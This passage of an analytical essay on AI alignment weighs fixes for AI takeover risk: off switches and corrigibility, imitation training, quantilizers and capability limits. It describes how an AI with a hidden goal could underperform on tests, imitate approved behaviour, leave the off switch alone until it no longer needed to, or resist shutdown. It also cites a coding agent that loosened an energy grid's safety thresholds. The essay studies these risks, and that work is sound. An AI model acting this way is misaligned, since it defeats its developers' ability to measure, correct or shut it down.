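If the robot's confidence is justified, it may be right to go ahead. The danger is a robot that becomes very confident because it started with wrong assumptions about what people want. It would be least willing to let its developers use the off switch when they most needed to. MIRI's writers called a related difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that defers only to learn has no reason to defer once it thinks it has learned everything people could teach it.

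The game partly answers the misspecified-values version by replacing a fixed objective with uncertainty about the right one. An AI with this uncertainty will often accept correction. Defenders can add that developers could make the AI slow to become confident and design it to treat any attempt to switch it off as strong evidence that it has made a mistake.

Making a robot uncertain about human values gives it no reason to defer to a person if those values aren't part of its goal. A robot that values only paperclips learns nothing about paperclips from the person's decision to allow or block an action. If the action would give it 10 paperclips and the person would allow it half the time, waiting for permission is worth 5 paperclips on average, while acting without permission is worth 10.

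Corrigibility can still work against the arbitrary-goal version if it is a rule about the AI's own conduct, as in Carlsmith's proposal for AIs that reject any option that involves resisting shutdown. Such an AI would not interfere with its off switch even if it was confident that the person shutting it down was making a mistake. Developers can also train this behaviour by interrupting the AI and rewarding it for stopping. Current models usually stop when users ask them to, which is mild evidence for the approach, though stopping rarely deprives them of anything that a hidden goal would need.

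### Train it to imitate

Marklund and colleagues apply their results only to objectives that score outcomes, so an AI could still be scored on its actions instead. The usual way to do this is to train it to copy what people do. An AI that chooses the action a considerate person would choose has no outcome to maximise, so the premise that its goal gives it a reason to seek power may not hold.

Training an AI to imitate people prevents most of the failures in the misspecified-values version. The examples can contain mistakes, but the AI will tend to repeat ordinary human mistakes rather than discover a strange plan that exploits a gap in a formula. Imitation gives weaker protection against the arbitrary-goal version. It doesn't reward dangerous plans, and most people never attempt anything like a takeover. But a system that has learned to copy people may still have acquired a goal of its own,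 and a system that was scheming would copy them just as well until it had a better option. An accurate copy of an ambitious person could also have that person's ambition.

An AI limited to copying people will have trouble doing what no person knows how to do. Marklund and colleagues use the example of curing cancer. Nobody can demonstrate the actions that lead to a cure, but a designer can reward success without knowing what those actions are.

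Limiting an AI to actions that humans would take or approve can make it less capable, as the board game Go shows on a small scale. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that, by the program's own estimate, a human player would have chosen about one time in 10,000. Some expert commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. A program that copied human players would almost never have played it, and an expert who had to approve each move might have rejected it.

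Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a compromise in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts with a range of actions that people might take, ranks them by how well they serve its objective, and picks at random from the top share *q*. It can make any action at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was to begin with. If one human action in a million would be disastrous, the worst possible result is:

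| Share of actions it picks from | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Top 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Top 1 in a million | No guarantee |

The bound is useful because it holds even if nobody knows what the objective has left out, but it weakens as the system makes more unusual choices. To play AlphaGo's move reliably, a quantilizer would need to pick from the top 1 in 10,000, and the guarantee would then allow a 1% chance of disaster on each choice. Over 100 independent choices, the chance of at least one disaster could reach 63%. The guarantee also applies only if the system really is a quantilizer, and training may not produce what developers specify.

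Defenders rightly point out that a system that only matched human experts could still be enormously valuable if it worked faster than they do and people could run thousands of copies. Developers could also allow some new ideas by rewarding actions that a person approves of in advance, as Christiano once proposed, instead of only those a person could have thought of. But if the person approves of whatever has produced good results before, the training starts to reward outcomes again. Commercial pressure also pushes developers toward rewarding outcomes, and they already train language models heavily on whether their code passes its tests.

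### Hold capability below the danger point

The last fix limits the AI's capabilities, so that the premise that it would be capable enough to succeed no longer holds. It is the only one of the six that works without knowledge of the AI's goal, so in principle it answers both versions of the argument for as long as the limit holds.

Marklund and colleagues describe two methods developers already use to limit optimisation. One keeps a model close to an earlier, safer version of itself during training, and the other stops training early. Both restrict how much the model learns about scoring well in its environment. The model keeps what it learned in pretraining, so these methods limit how hard it pursues the training objective more than they limit its general ability. Developers can also restrict what a model can do, for example by keeping it off the internet.

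An AI becomes dangerous at a different point in each version. With a misspecified objective, the harm depends on what people have put the AI in charge of. The coding agent that loosened an energy grid's safety thresholds didn't need to overpower anyone, because the company had already given it the code. A fairly weak AI could therefore do great damage in the wrong job, and limiting its authority might help as much as limiting its capabilities. With an arbitrary goal, the AI becomes dangerous when trying to take control is worth the risk, and that point comes sooner if people would probably switch it off.

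Limiting optimisation also has different benefits under each version. Marklund and colleagues' proof that limited optimisation can do some good applies only if the objective reflects, at least slightly, what people want. An AI with an arbitrary goal might still do useful work, but only because cooperating served that goal.

An AI with a non-human goal would have a reason to defeat a limit on its abilities. It could do badly on purpose when developers tested it, or behave well and wait for them to build a stronger system. An AI with a misstated objective, such as reducing power cuts, would have less reason to hide what it can do, though it might still do so if it expected developers to replace it.

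Limiting capability means giving up everything that a more capable system would have achieved, and Marklund and colleagues describe reducing the risk without that sacrifice as an important open problem. A company that accepts the limit also has to worry about rivals that don't. Supporters answer that the limit doesn't have to be permanent. Capability is easier to measure than a goal, and systems just below the danger point might help researchers learn how to go further safely. That is a good argument for stopping short of the danger point if somebody can tell roughly where it is.

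### An easier target that still has to be hit

Giving a model a better understanding of human values fixes much of the problem in the misspecified-values version, because people can ask the model to judge thousands of outcomes and correct its bad answers. In the arbitrary-goal version, an AI with the wrong goal could give exactly the same answers, so better answers are much weaker evidence that the problem is fixed.

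The arbitrary-goal version is also easier to answer because an AI doesn't need all of human values to be safe. A firm rule against resisting correction would be enough for many purposes, and even slight concern for people might prevent extinction. An AI's goal could also be to find out what people want and act on it. Arbital's page on fully updated deference, which *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes, suggested that this goal could take much less to describe than the values themselves, but added that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for one had quickly failed.

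People can now state the goal in a sentence of English, and a language model will understand it. The remaining task is what Soares calls "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", which he thinks is most of the alignment problem. Critics can reasonably say that developers already point models at helpfulness with some success. The disagreement is about whether that success would continue in a system able to take control, and choosing a simple goal doesn't resolve it. Even if each of 100 such systems had a 99% chance of acquiring the safe goal its developers intended, and the failures were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one had a different goal.

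Developers could combine several fixes. If four safeguards each failed 10% of the time, independently, all four would fail together only once in 10,000 cases. This is a strong reason to combine them against ordinary mistakes in an objective. The case for combining them is weaker against a schemer, because the same hidden goal could lead an AI to satisfy the judge, recite the rules, copy approved behaviour and leave the off switch alone until it no longer needed to. Limits on capability don't fail in the same way, so they are a useful addition.

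| Fix | Premise it attacks | Misspecified-values version | Arbitrary-goal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the AI interpret what people mean, or use a model as judge | The AI's goals differ from human ones | Answers much of it, except where a hard search finds plans that fool the judge | Answers little, because understanding a value is not the same as pursuing it |
| Write a longer list of rules or values | The AI's goals differ from human ones | Helps, especially if the AI understands the reasons for the rules | Fails unless training makes the AI follow the list |
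| Give it a small task, or settle for good enough | The AI's goal gives it a reason to take control | Helps, but a small task can still lead to extreme methods | Fails if the learned goal is larger than the task |
| Keep an off switch | The AI could succeed in taking control | Helps if the AI is unsure what people want | Works only if training instils a firm rule against resisting |
| Train it to imitate approved actions | The AI's goal gives it a reason to take control | Answers most of it, but sacrifices abilities that people lack | Helps somewhat, but a schemer can also imitate |
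| Hold capability below the danger point | The AI is capable enough to succeed | Works while the limit holds, if people also restrict what the AI controls | Works while the limit holds, but the AI has a reason to defeat it |
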